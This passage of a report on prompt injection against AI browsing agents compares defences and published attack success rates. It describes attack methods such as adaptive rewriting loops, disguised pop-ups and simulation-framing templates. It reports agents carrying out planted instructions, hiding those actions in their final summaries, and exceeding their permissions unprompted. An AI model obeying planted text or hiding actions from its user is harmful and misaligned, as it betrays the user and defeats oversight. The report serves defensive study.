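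Replacing the user with an automated reviewer isn't obviously better for everyone. In an earlier test, Anthropic's reviewer missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far. Anthropic acknowledges that someone who already reviews every action carefully is arguably worse off with the automated reviewer, and it still recommends personal review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

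This suggests that products should ask for confirmation rarely, and give users enough information each time to judge the consequences. Such requests would take longer to read, about 33 seconds instead of 16 in Hossain and colleagues' study. Their volunteers made only 12 decisions in about 20 minutes, so it is unclear whether people would keep reading the longer requests after weeks of harmless ones.

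## What do the other defences do, and what does each leave open?

Confirmation requests rely on the user to catch an attack. The defences that work without the user fall into three groups. Training makes the model harder to deceive. Filters are separate programs that check what the agent reads or what it is about to do. Limits on authority restrict what the agent can do, even when an attacker has deceived it. Training and filters lower the chance that an attack succeeds. Some limits can rule out a particular kind of harm, but they also stop the agent from doing some useful work.

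### Training against an automated attacker

OpenAI and Anthropic train their models with reinforcement learning, in which a model practises a task and gets a reward for doing it well. Anthropic puts injections into simulated web pages and rewards the model for recognising them and refusing to follow them, even if they sound urgent or official. A model trained this way learns from the attacks it encounters in training, so the company needs a good supply of them.

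OpenAI automated the search for new attacks. Its attacker is also a language model, and it learns from its own successes and failures. The process for Atlas worked like this:

1. The attacker model drafts an injection and sends it to a simulator.
2. The simulator runs the browsing agent on that text and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions.
3. The attacker uses the record to revise the injection, and repeats this several times before settling on a final version.
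4. OpenAI trains the agent to ignore the attacks that succeed, starting with those it currently resists worst.

The full record is important because an attack may need many steps, and nearly all early attempts fail. Knowing only that an attempt had failed would give the attacker little indication of what to change. OpenAI reports that the attacker learned to lead agents through harmful tasks of tens or even hundreds of steps, and that it found strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's human testing or in outside reports. OpenAI can also feed new techniques from real attacks into the same process.

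Training adds almost no inconvenience for the user, since the agent asks no extra questions and keeps all its abilities. But it comes with no guarantee, and OpenAI says the nature of prompt injection makes guarantees difficult. The agent trains against the attacks that the automated attacker finds, and a person may think of others. Anthropic reports that human security researchers consistently beat automated systems at finding creative attacks.

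A company also has to achieve this resistance again with each model, because greater capability evidently doesn't by itself make a model resistant. In Anthropic's browser tests without safeguards, attacks succeeded far more often against Claude Mythos 5, one of its most capable models, than against Claude Sonnet 5.

### Filters on what the agent reads

A filter on incoming content, or "AI firewall", is often a small language model that scores how likely a page or message is to contain an injection. Developers can add one without changing the agent. If the filter flags something, the product can drop the content, stop the task or warn the agent.

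Auto mode, Anthropic's automated replacement for most permission prompts, responds to suspected attacks by adding a warning to distrust the content and return to what the user asked for. In Chrome, a classifier checks every page the agent sees while the main model is working, and stops actions that stem from content it classifies as an attack (Parker, 2025, *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*).

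Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested fifteen filters on harmless output from the tools in two sets of simulated agent tasks. The share they flagged ranged from none to over 90%. One filter, PIGuard, gave its highest possible score to a message saying only that a password had been updated. It flagged 29.5% of the harmless outputs in one set and would have blocked 59.8% of the tasks, since most tasks involve several outputs.

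The share of attacks a filter caught varied widely between tests. Liu set each filter's threshold so that it flagged only 1% of harmless items. PIGuard caught 95.1% of the injections in a benchmark that had supplied some of its training material, but 2.1% in another. A Horizon-Labs filter trained on text resembling an agent's real input did best on both sets of agent tasks, catching 82.2% and 100% of the injections with almost no false alarms. Filters can therefore work well against familiar kinds of attack. However, Liu used fixed attacks and expects an attacker who targeted a particular filter to get more past it.

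In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested defences against an attacker who put a pop-up on a web page and could revise it for up to ten rounds, using feedback from the defence. The pop-ups looked like ordinary notices, and nothing visible showed where their buttons led, so a filter that saw only a screenshot lacked the information it needed to detect the attack. The defences included filters on pages and actions, and extra instructions to the agent. Averaged over the defences, about 92% of the attacks reached their goal.

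### Why a small false-positive rate is still a problem

Most web pages contain no attack, so even an accurate filter can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose that one page in 10,000 is malicious. A filter with a false-positive rate of 1.35%, which Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BrowseSafe++*, report for their own small detector when it reads a page's HTML, would wrongly flag about 135 of the other 9,999:

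9,999 × 0.0135 ≈ 135

That is 135 false alarms for each real attack. Even if the filter caught every attack, fewer than 1% of its alarms would be right. The table shows how this changes with the false-positive rate. The last column assumes that errors on different pages are independent.

| False-positive rate | False alarms per real attack | Share of alarms that are real | Chance of a false alarm in a 50-page task |
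|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1 | 50% | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 9% | 5% |
| 1.35% | 135 | 0.7% | 49% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 0.1% | 99% |

The figure of one page in 10,000 is an assumption, but in real data, too, most flagged pages contained no injection. Chen and colleagues started with over a million pages that a deployed browser agent's classifier or keyword rules had marked as suspicious. When they checked these pages more carefully, they found an injection in only 5.3%.

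If a filter interrupted the user at every alarm, people would quickly learn to ignore it. This is one reason to warn the agent instead. A false alarm then does little harm, but a correct alarm may also be less effective, because the attacker is trying to deceive the same model that reads the warning.

### Filters on what the agent does

The second layer of auto mode is a classifier that checks the agent's actions. Anthropic hides the agent's explanations and the content of pages and files from the classifier, so planted text can't reach it directly. Suppose a file contains an instruction to send the user's passwords to a website for "validation", and the agent tries to do so. The classifier doesn't receive the file, but it can still detect that the user didn't ask for this.

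The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and errs on the side of blocking, so it wrongly flagged 8.5% of 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff. The second reconsiders the flagged actions more carefully, which reduced the false-positive rate to 0.4%. But it also raised the share of harmful actions the classifier missed, from 1.8% to 5.7% of 1,000 artificial exfiltration attempts.

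After a false alarm, the agent usually only has to retry. The classifier returns its reason for blocking the action, and the agent looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in total, the system stops and prompts the user. This also limits how long a deceived agent can keep trying.

Chrome uses the same principle in its User Alignment Critic, a second model that vetoes proposed actions that don't serve the user's goal. The critic receives a description of each action but no unfiltered page content. SUPERVISOR does read text from the page, which gives it more information but also exposes it to anything an attacker has written there.

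Filters that don't process the page's content have trouble when a harmful action looks like part of the task. If a user asks an agent to pay an invoice, the filter can confirm that the user requested a payment, but it can't distinguish the supplier's account number from an attacker's. Anthropic acknowledges this kind of weakness and accepts it in return for better resistance to injection. A related problem caused most of the classifier's misses in tests on agents that had exceeded their permissions without any attacker involved. The classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission.

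Anthropic argues that combining the two layers helps because an attack has to get past both. If each layer independently missed 10% of attacks, only 1% would get past both. That figure is probably too low for social engineering, because a request that looks like an ordinary part of the task may get past both layers for the same reason.

### What a company lets its customer-service staff do

OpenAI models the third group of defences on customer service. A worker acts for the company but deals with people who may lie to get a refund, or even make threats. The company trains its staff and gives them rules, but it also expects some customers to fool them. Its software therefore flags likely phishing emails and caps the refunds a worker can give, however convincing the customer's story is.

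OpenAI recommends that developers ask which controls would apply to a person in the agent's position, and then build them. These controls can hold even when the model is deceived, because ordinary software enforces them. When the model tries to open a site or send a file, the software allows or blocks the action by a rule that persuasion can't change.

Leaving the agent logged out is the simplest limit. An agent without access to the user's mailbox can't forward the user's email, whatever instructions a web page contains. OpenAI recommended logged-out mode to Atlas users whenever a task didn't need their accounts, and otherwise advised logging in only to the sites the task required. A logged-out agent can still give the user false information or leak what the user has told it. It also can't do many of the tasks people want an agent for, such as answering email.

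Lockdown Mode in ChatGPT is a much stricter defence. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) describes it as an optional setting for people with unusually high security needs. It protects them from attacks on their browsing agent mainly by turning off Agent Mode, the feature that lets ChatGPT act in a browser. It also turns off Deep Research and file downloads, and it limits ChatGPT to stored copies of web pages, so browsing sends no live request to an attacker's server.

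In Lockdown Mode, a planted instruction in a stored page or an uploaded file can still affect ChatGPT's answer. OpenAI also says that data could still get out through apps the user leaves enabled or through undiscovered techniques, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft*.

### Safe Url

Safe Url is a narrower limit, aimed at the danger that an agent gives away private data by putting it in a web address. The obvious alternative is to let the agent open only well-known sites. But a link to a trusted site can redirect the browser somewhere else, so approving the first site doesn't settle where the request ends up. OpenAI therefore checks the exact address:

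1. A crawler, a program that explores public web pages as a search engine does, records the addresses it finds. It has no access to anyone's conversations or accounts.
2. When the agent is about to open an address automatically, the software looks for that exact address in the record.
3. If the address is there, the agent loads it.
4. If it isn't, the software either blocks it and tells the agent to try another way, or asks the user to approve it.

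A URL that was already public before the conversation is much less likely to contain the user's data. If an attacker persuades the agent to add the user's email address to the end of a link, the crawler will almost certainly never have found the resulting URL. The check works even if the agent is fully persuaded to open the link, because it doesn't depend on the agent's reasoning. Chrome applies a similar rule to URLs that its model writes.

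This defence can flag legitimate addresses that aren't public. A parcel-tracking link made for one customer, for example, probably won't be in the record, so the user may see a warning about a harmless page. The user then has to decide whether to proceed, so the defence has the same weaknesses as other confirmation requests.

The record may include an attacker's own page, which the agent can then load and read for instructions. Data can also leave by other routes. In the Reddit attack on Comet, the agent posted the login code in a comment, which a check on addresses wouldn't catch. Embrace The Red considers Safe Url a significant improvement but says that limited leakage through addresses remains possible.

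### Which sites the agent may touch

Google's published design for Chrome, described by Parker, limits the agent to sites relevant to the current task. It uses one list of sites the agent may only read and another of sites where it may also click and type. The browser can withhold everything else from the agent's model, including advertisements in frames from unrelated sites. Before the agent can visit a new site, a separate model checks whether the site is relevant to the user's request. That model doesn't receive untrusted web content, so a malicious page can't influence it directly.

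This design would probably have stopped the attack on Comet. The user wanted a summary of a Reddit discussion, which gives no reason to open Gmail or a Perplexity account page. The agent could have been fooled by the comment and still not have reached the login code. The design would not have stopped the resignation letter, because the user's request concerned email, and the agent read the planted message and sent the letter from the same mailbox.

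The lists also depend on a model's judgement about which sites are relevant. The agent can't finish its work if they are too narrow, and they protect very little if they are too broad. When someone asks an agent to find the best deal on a fridge, neither the user nor Chrome can name every shop in advance.

Google started with a simpler version that kept only the list of sites where the agent could both read and act. That may explain why Roesner and Kohlbrenner found early in 2026 that Chrome with Gemini still read frames from other sites. In August, *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026) again presented the limit on sites as a main part of Chrome's protection, along with the critic and human approval, but it did not say whether Google had added the separate read-only list.

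### Planning before reading

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, is designed to prevent planted text from changing the agent's plan. It builds on Willison's idea of using two language models, one that plans and another that reads untrusted material. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls them the planning model and the quarantined model.

Suppose a user asks an agent to send meeting notes to a colleague whose email address appears in them. The planning model receives only this request. It writes a short program that opens the notes, finds the colleague's address and sends the notes there. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the quarantined model to find the address in the notes. The quarantined model has no tools, and the program uses its output as the address, so an instruction hidden in the notes can't add a step.

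The hidden text could still make the quarantined model return the attacker's address. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), CaMeL deals with this by labelling every value with where it came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these labels against a policy, which could, for example, forbid sending private notes to an address that isn't on their list of permitted readers.

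This is hard in a browser because a model usually has to see the page before it can choose the next step. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. A planning model writes a plan with a branch for each situation it can foresee, such as a cookie banner appearing. A quarantined model looks at the screen and reports what is there, and the interpreter picks the matching branch.

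The plans averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for CaMeL's plans in an earlier benchmark. Roughly half of each plan went unused. The system kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models on a test of ordinary computer tasks. That is impressive for an agent whose planner never sees the screen, but losing at least 43% of performance would deter most users.

An attacker can also deceive the quarantined model about which branch to take. In one of the researchers' tests, an advertisement looked like a cookie banner. The plan already included a step for closing such banners, so the agent clicked the advertisement and went to the attacker's site. A policy could more easily catch misuse of an action with a clear effect, such as "send email", than misuse of a click, which could close a banner or delete a file depending on where it lands. The researchers therefore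 left out CaMeL's policies and tested checks that compare several views of the page. These checks lower the risk but don't remove it.

### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow control, an older idea in computer security, labels data and restricts what a program may do with anything derived from it. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, applied it to agents in a system called FIDES. One label records whether the data came from a trusted source. Anything that draws on untrusted data becomes untrusted too. The other label lists who may read the data. When an agent combines two documents, only people allowed to read both may read the result:

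{Ana, Ben, Carla} ∩ {Ben, Carla, Dev} = {Ben, Carla}

Software then uses the labels to check two rules. The agent may take a consequential action only if everything that influenced the decision is trusted, and it may send data only to people on the list of readers. With suitable rules in place, FIDES stopped every attack in the AgentDojo benchmark, but practical attacks got through when the same model ran with the rules switched off.

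The first rule is very strict for a browsing agent because almost every web page is untrusted. Once the agent has read a stranger's email, it can't send anything on the user's behalf without approval. This would have stopped the agent from sending the resignation letter, but also from sending a genuine reply after reading the same inbox.

FIDES, a system by Costa and colleagues, loosens this restriction. It stores untrusted text where the planner can't see it, and a quarantined model answers narrow questions about the text, for example with yes or no. An answer that short leaves no room for an instruction, though it may still be wrong. Under the same rules, FIDES with GPT-4o completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent, and 16% more with a stronger reasoning model.

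Some tasks don't fit into narrow questions. Costa and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to complete the tasks due today in a to-do app. The agent has to read the list to know what to do, so the list contains its instructions. If other people can add to the list, no label can show which entries the user would want done. The same is true when a user asks an agent to deal with their inbox or follow a website's steps for renewing a passport. CaMeL has difficulty with these tasks for the same reason.

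Labels can at least reduce how often the agent interrupts the user. In *Flowsh*, Kim, Trampert and colleagues (2026) built a system for agents that use a computer's command line. It monitors which files and network connections each command uses, holds back changes to files until it has checked them, and blocks forbidden network requests. It asks the user only when its rules can't show that an action is safe. They compared it with a permissive sandbox, an isolated environment with fixed limits, that asked about every action it couldn't guarantee was safe.

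| Tasks | Reduction in approval requests per completed task | Fall in task completion |
|---|---|---|
| 17 office-type tasks | 5.8 times fewer | 7.9 percentage points |
| Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks | 22.5 times fewer | 9.7 percentage points |

In a separate test of Flowsh without approvals, none of the 19 attacks succeeded, even when the researchers let the attacker dictate everything the model wrote after the injection. This shows that a limit can hold even when the model fails completely. However, Flowsh controls commands rather than clicks, so the test doesn't measure how well a browser version would work. SOPGuard, which also labels data by its source, is closer to a browser version, but it relies on a model to keep the labels attached.

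### Can the problem be solved?

OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". It hoped to keep finding attacks before outsiders did. When Anthropic introduced Claude Opus 4.5, it wrote that no browser agent was immune and that a 1% attack success rate was still a meaningful risk.

The case for near-immunity came in July 2026 with Claude Opus 5. Anthropic tested it on 129 browser scenarios with ten attempts at each, and no attack succeeded when auto mode was on. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* called this a big deal given OpenAI's statement. The argument is that training stops most attacks and two further layers stop the rest. Without any safeguards, 3.7% of attempts succeeded, so the near-immunity depended on the safeguards as well as the model.

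This is progress, but it doesn't show that OpenAI was wrong. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of what attackers might do, a result of 0 out of 129 would be compatible with attacks succeeding in up to about 2.3% of scenarios, at the 95% confidence level. Attackers also look for whatever the test left out, rather than choosing at random. Anthropic warns in the same document that a model can do well against known attacks and remain vulnerable to new ones.

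Crosley reports in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that Rehberger defeated Claude Code's auto mode with Opus 5 in most of a small number of trials in August 2026, although an evaluation that Anthropic had commissioned found no successful attacks. Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people for approval, but notes that it missed 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment with human testers.

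The two sides are partly talking about different things. A very low attack success rate would be enough for many users, just as people use email even though spam filters sometimes fail, but it would not be enough for a company whose agent handles millions of payments and faces attackers who keep trying. On the evidence so far, OpenAI's statement holds for agents that read anything and act anywhere. For narrower tasks, designers can already guarantee that certain harms won't happen, if they build the limits correctly and the user accepts that the agent can do less.

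## How often do attacks succeed against current agents?

Published attack success rates against recent agents range from 0% to about 95%. Much of this spread comes from what the testers counted and how hard they let the attacker try, though the agents also differ. For Claude Sonnet 5 alone, tests published between July and October 2026 found attack success rates from 0% to 41%.

### What a success rate counts

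Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 includes a browser test built on attacks by professional red-teamers, who attack a system so that its makers can fix it. The attacker gets ten attempts at each of 129 scenarios. Against an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, with the safeguards off, 31.5% of attempts succeeded, and at least one attempt succeeded in 81 scenarios (63%). The 63% is more useful to someone who expects the attacker to keep trying.

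It isn't possible to calculate one rate from the other. If every attempt had an independent 31.5% chance of success, nearly every scenario would have fallen within ten attempts:

1 − (1 − 0.315)¹⁰ ≈ 0.98

The real figure was much lower because all the successes came from 81 scenarios, where about half of the attempts worked. No attempts worked in the other 48. Repeating an attack therefore helps less than the formula predicts, unless the attacker also changes the attack.

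Many published rates cover only one attempt. For example, *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's results, gives 17.8% for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, in a test of operating a computer through its screen. How much the rate rises with more attempts depends on the attacker. In BrowseSafe++, Chen and colleagues attacked Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, and succeeded on 4% of tasks at the first attempt, 79% by the eighth and 94% by the 64th. The attacker rewrote the text after each failure, so the rise comes from learning as well as repetition.

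A fixed attack, by contrast, uses the same text whatever the agent does. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes both kinds of test on Beam, an AI model that anyone can download. In the fixed test, Reflection planted one message, written as if it came from the user, in material such as emails. The message worked in 3.1% of runs on one set of tasks and 3.6% on another. In the other test, Gray Swan, a security company, ran an automated attacker that had up to 200 attempts at each scenario. Few attempts succeeded, but the attacker could still find a working attack in most scenarios.

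The fixed message worked on other downloadable models in 0% to 45.4% of runs, depending on the model. Adding a short paragraph of instructions to the agent's prompt cut the rate for one of them, Inkling 1T, from 43.4% to 1.1% on the first set of tasks. However, Reflection warns that its test doesn't measure resistance to attackers who adapt to the model or to the instructions.

Another model in that test, Nemotron 3 Ultra, had an attack success rate of 1.2% on the same tasks, but it completed only 61% of them when there was no attack. An agent that often fails at ordinary tasks will also often fail to carry out an attacker's instructions, so the low attack success rate may partly reflect the model's limited ability.

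Finally, success rates depend heavily on whether the testers attacked the model alone or with its safeguards. Auto mode, Anthropic's combination of filters on what the agent reads and does, cut the rate for Opus 4.8 from 31.5% of attempts to 0.08%, or one attempt in 1,290. The lower rate is closer to what a customer gets. Anthropic says that Claude Cowork, the product it used for the test, always runs with at least the filters on incoming content.

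### The Gray Swan competition and concealment

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on the largest public test of indirect injection, a three-week competition that Gray Swan ran for human attackers with a prize pool of $40,000. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 of these (about 3%) succeeded. Staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American governments' AI institutes helped write the paper.

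In 18 of the 41 scenarios the agent used software tools such as an email program, in 15 it wrote code, and in eight it operated websites through the screen. Each scenario gave the participant a place to plant text and a specific harmful action to make the agent take. The success rates cover 37 scenarios because the organisers left out the four in a preliminary round.

To succeed, participants usually had to make the agent take the harmful action and also achieve concealment, which means that the agent's final response to the user shows no sign of the attack. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and a marketing email contains the planted text. The attack succeeds if the assistant marks a message about a critical deadline as read and then leaves the deadline out of a normal-looking summary.

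Concealment matters because most users see little besides the agent's final response. The full record of the agent's actions is often available, but it can be too long to check. If the agent reports an attack, the user may still have time to change a password or cancel a payment, whereas the user first learns of a concealed attack when the damage appears.

Ordinary software checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model scored the final response. Seven of the 41 scenarios counted only the action, and the other 34 also tested concealment. The organisers based the passing score for the response on experience with earlier competitions and did not tune it on this data.

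Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest success rate, at 0.5% of attempts, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest, at 8.5%. These rates would have been considerably higher without the concealment requirement. Gemini took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its final response passed in about 53% of those cases:

0.16 × 0.53 ≈ 0.085

Opus 4.5 took the harmful action in roughly 2% of attempts and concealed it in only 24% of those, so the attack fully succeeded about 0.5% of the time. Comparing that 0.5% with a rate from a test that ignores concealment would make the model look about four times safer than it was. Resisting the harmful action and being open about it also seem to be partly separate, since some models that rarely took the action were fairly likely to hide it when they did.

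Although only 0.5% of attempts against Opus 4.5 succeeded, participants beat it at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios, and they beat Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Successes against each model accumulated at a fairly steady rate, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas.

The eight website scenarios are the most relevant to browsing agents. Attacks there succeeded in 3.1% of attempts overall, compared with 4.8% for agents using tools and 2.5% for coding agents. Rates varied widely between models. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in 16.2% of attempts on websites, about twice its rate with tools. Opus 4.5 was also more vulnerable on websites, but its rate of 1.1% was still far below Gemini's.

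Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are in a single turn. Participants saw the whole conversation before they wrote their text, and they knew exactly which action the agent had to take, which a real attacker usually wouldn't. But the rates average over people of very different ability, so "upper bound" is too strong. A few skilled participants produced a disproportionate share of the successes, and a team of people like them would presumably have succeeded more than 0.5% of the time.

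The organisers also reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model. The 44 attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time. Attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, one of the more vulnerable models, never worked on Opus 4.5. So an attacker who doesn't know which agent will read a page does best to practise on the most resistant one. One template that presented the conversation as a simulation worked with minimal changes in 21 scenarios and on nine models. It resembles the game in LayerX's BioShocking attack.

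The models in the competition are now old, and all but three ran without extended thinking, the step-by-step reasoning that many products now use by default. In the transfer tests, attacks succeeded against Kimi K2 30% of the time with thinking and 35% without it, which is weak evidence that thinking helps.

### BrowseSafe++: injections from live websites

Competitors write attacks for a prize, against scenarios that someone else designed. BrowseSafe++ (Chen et al., October 2026) instead starts from injections that a deployed browsing agent encountered. Several of the researchers work at Perplexity.

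The collection contains 38,675 pairs of web pages. Each pair consists of a page with an injection and the same page without it, and comes with a task a user might want done there. For 32,187 pairs, the injection came from a live website between September 2025 and September 2026. The rest came from BrowseSafe, an earlier benchmark. The researchers kept the wording of every injection and rewrote the page around it to protect people's privacy.

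To measure attack success, they gave seven models 1,024 of the tasks in a sandbox with imitation files, messages and private data. The attacker began with the original injection. If it failed, this cycle followed:

1. A checking program identified which parts of the attacker's goal the agent had not met.
2. A language model studied the agent's actions and answer to work out why the attack had failed.
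3. Another model rewrote the injection, changing its wording, format or position on the page.
4. The researchers reset the sandbox and tried again, up to 64 attempts in all.

The attacker could not change the user's task or the rest of the page. The table shows the share of tasks on which the attacker reached its goal.

| Model | Original injection | State-changing goals, up to 64 attempts | Answer-only goals, up to 64 attempts | All goals, up to 64 attempts |
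|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 7.90% | 40.57% | 30.66% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 28.52% | 81.43% | 65.23% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 59.45% | 86.00% | 78.81% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 83.51% | 96.86% | 92.87% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.00% | 82.13% | 98.00% | 93.55% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.93% | 90.03% | 96.86% | 95.02% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 91.41% | 97.00% | 95.41% |

The original injections hardly ever worked, but the rewritten ones worked most of the time on most models. A model's attack success rate with the original injections also didn't predict its rate with the rewritten ones. Kimi K2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 both had a rate of 0.59% with the original injections, but Kimi K2 was the most vulnerable model in the table to the rewritten ones.

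The starting rates were probably low in part because the injections were crude. The researchers labelled 96% of the injections in the full collection as explicitly worded, and models have been trained for years to resist open commands. The collection also consists largely of pages that the agent's own classifier had flagged, so it probably underrepresents subtle attacks that the classifier missed. The 0.49% to 4% range therefore reflects injections that people have posted and a classifier has detected, and doesn't show how often a capable attacker could succeed.

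An answer-only attack aims only to change what the agent tells the user, while a state-changing attack has to make the agent alter something, for example by sending a message or editing a file. Sonnet 5 was about five times as vulnerable to answer-only attacks as to state-changing ones, and GPT-5.5 about three times. The type of attack made much less difference for the four most vulnerable models.

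The overall rates are closer to the answer-only results because the percentages imply about 700 answer-only tasks and only 291 state-changing ones. A changed answer can do harm, for example by giving a false phone number for the user's bank, but it can also be just a nuisance. About a third of the injections in the full collection aimed only to disrupt the task. For concerns about stolen data or unauthorised actions, the 7.90% for Sonnet 5 is more relevant than the 30.66%.

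The attacker in these tests could read the agent's answers, watch its actions and learn exactly which conditions its attack had failed to meet. Few real attackers would get so much feedback, although Guardio got much of it by intercepting Comet's traffic. But the attacker succeeded against all seven models on 284 of the tasks, so its success did not depend entirely on the peculiarities of one model.

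The researchers also put their own detector in front of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite to block suspicious pages. It blocked 94.5% of the pages with original injections. Against the adaptive attacker, it reduced the share of tasks in which an attack succeeded within eight attempts from 79% to 60%, and within 64 attempts from 94% to 84%. The attacker needed more attempts on average, but it usually found a version that the detector let through. The detector also blocked some harmless pages, and the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed fell from 97.9% to 91.2%.

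In 182 of the 194 successful state-changing attacks on the protected agent in those runs, the agent also completed the user's task. The attacker did not have to hide anything, and the agent may sometimes have mentioned the extra action. But a user who gets the result they wanted has little reason to look for signs of an attack, and a test that treats a finished task as evidence of safety would miss nearly all of these attacks.

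### Following an injection that the model can recognise

Chen and colleagues also tested whether models avoid following injections they can detect. They gave each of 15 models the same pages in two separate runs, one where it only had to decide whether the page contained an injection and one where it had to carry out the user's task. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, it flagged the same page in the detection run.

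Strong models flag nearly every injection when asked to look for one, which makes that percentage less surprising. Sonnet 5's scores imply that it flagged about 98% of the pages with injections, so it would have flagged almost any injection it followed. More strikingly, it both flagged and followed the injection on 19.7% of pages. The rate was 15.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, 12.7% for Claude Fable 5.1 and only 1.6% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, all from September 2026.

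These rates are not comparable with those in the table above, where an attack counted only if it achieved its whole goal. Here, an attack counted even if the agent only partly followed the injection, such as by adopting a tone or format that only the injection had requested. The agent also had instructions to complete every step without pausing for confirmation. This explains how Sonnet 5 could at least partly follow a fifth of the injections, while the original injections achieved their full goal on only 2% of tasks.

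The study doesn't establish why models do this. One plausible reason is that an ordinary task doesn't prompt the model to check whether the page contains an attack. GPT-4o treated contradictions in much the same way in the AgentBait tests. A model may also notice an instruction, judge it harmless and follow it. False alarms could also help explain the behavior. Sonnet 5 flagged 21% of the clean pages in the same format, and an agent that refused every page it found suspicious would not be very useful.

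A company that reports only how well its model detects injections has therefore not shown that its agent resists them. The result further supports using a separate detection program.

### What the companies' own tests found

Anthropic gives the most detailed figures for browsing. In its test, the agent always encounters the attack, so the rates don't account for the chance that an agent never reads a planted page. A program in each test environment checks whether the attack worked, and Anthropic says it never uses these environments in training. The table shows the results with extended thinking.

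| Model | Attempts that succeeded, no safeguards | Scenarios with a success, no safeguards | Attempts that succeeded, auto mode | Scenarios with a success, auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 9 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 71 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 0.08% | 1 of 129 |

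Opus 5 was much more resistant to attacks than Opus 4.8, but the models' ranking changes from one setting to another. In a computer use test with 14 scenarios and 200 attempts at each, attacks succeeded in 0.54% of attempts against Opus 5, 0.82% against Mythos 5 and 2.25% against Sonnet 5. In the browser, nearly 30% of attempts against Mythos 5 succeeded. The effect of extended thinking also varies by setting, as it made Opus 4.8 more vulnerable in the browser but less vulnerable when writing code.

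Comparing figures from different system cards is even riskier. *Prompt Injection Robustness* reports that attacks in the browser succeeded against Mythos Preview, an earlier model in the same line as Mythos 5, in 1 of 148 scenarios without safeguards. Attacks succeeded against Mythos 5 in 71 of 129 scenarios. The later model may be worse, but the set of scenarios also changed, and Anthropic may have made the new set harder.

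Anthropic compared different companies' models on a newer benchmark from Gray Swan's competitions, with 28 new scenarios and 1,130 attacks that had worked on several models. It covers tools, coding and computer use. The figures are the chance that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts.

| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
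| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

The Decoder also reports a figure of 2.8% for Claude Fable 5. A single attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, a higher rate than attackers achieved with 15 attempts against Opus 5.

Anthropic ran this comparison itself, and its models did best. The gap is too large to dismiss for that reason, and Claude models also did best in the original competition, which Gray Swan ran. But the benchmark uses a fixed set of attacks, so it measures resistance only to attacks that people have already found. After the first competition, Gray Swan gave each participating lab the attacks on that lab's own models to help it improve its defences. Labs that made good use of them may be better prepared for similar attacks than for new ones.

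Anthropic has released newer models since Opus 5, which dates from July 2026. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the system card from September, reports that resistance to indirect injection improved again.

Live bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding flaws, could test agents harder because the attackers choose their own methods. Anthropic included results from one in earlier system cards. In July 2026 it was still setting up the bounty for Opus 5 and promised to add the results later. In November, Reflection described a three-week public bounty run by Gray Swan, in which people attack agents inside the software customers use. Reflection calls this the largest and most realistic challenge of its kind, but its report includes no results.

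### What zero successes in 129 scenarios can show

The 2.3% limit on the true rate for Opus 5 with auto mode comes from a short calculation. Suppose that attacks succeed in a share *p* of all scenarios like the ones in the test, and that the 129 are a random sample of them. The chance of seeing no success at all is then:

(1 − *p*)¹²⁹

If *p* were 1%, this would be about 27%, so a test of this size would often miss a real weakness. The usual way to set an upper limit is to find the value of *p* at which a result of zero would occur only 5% of the time:

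(1 − *p*)¹²⁹ = 0.05

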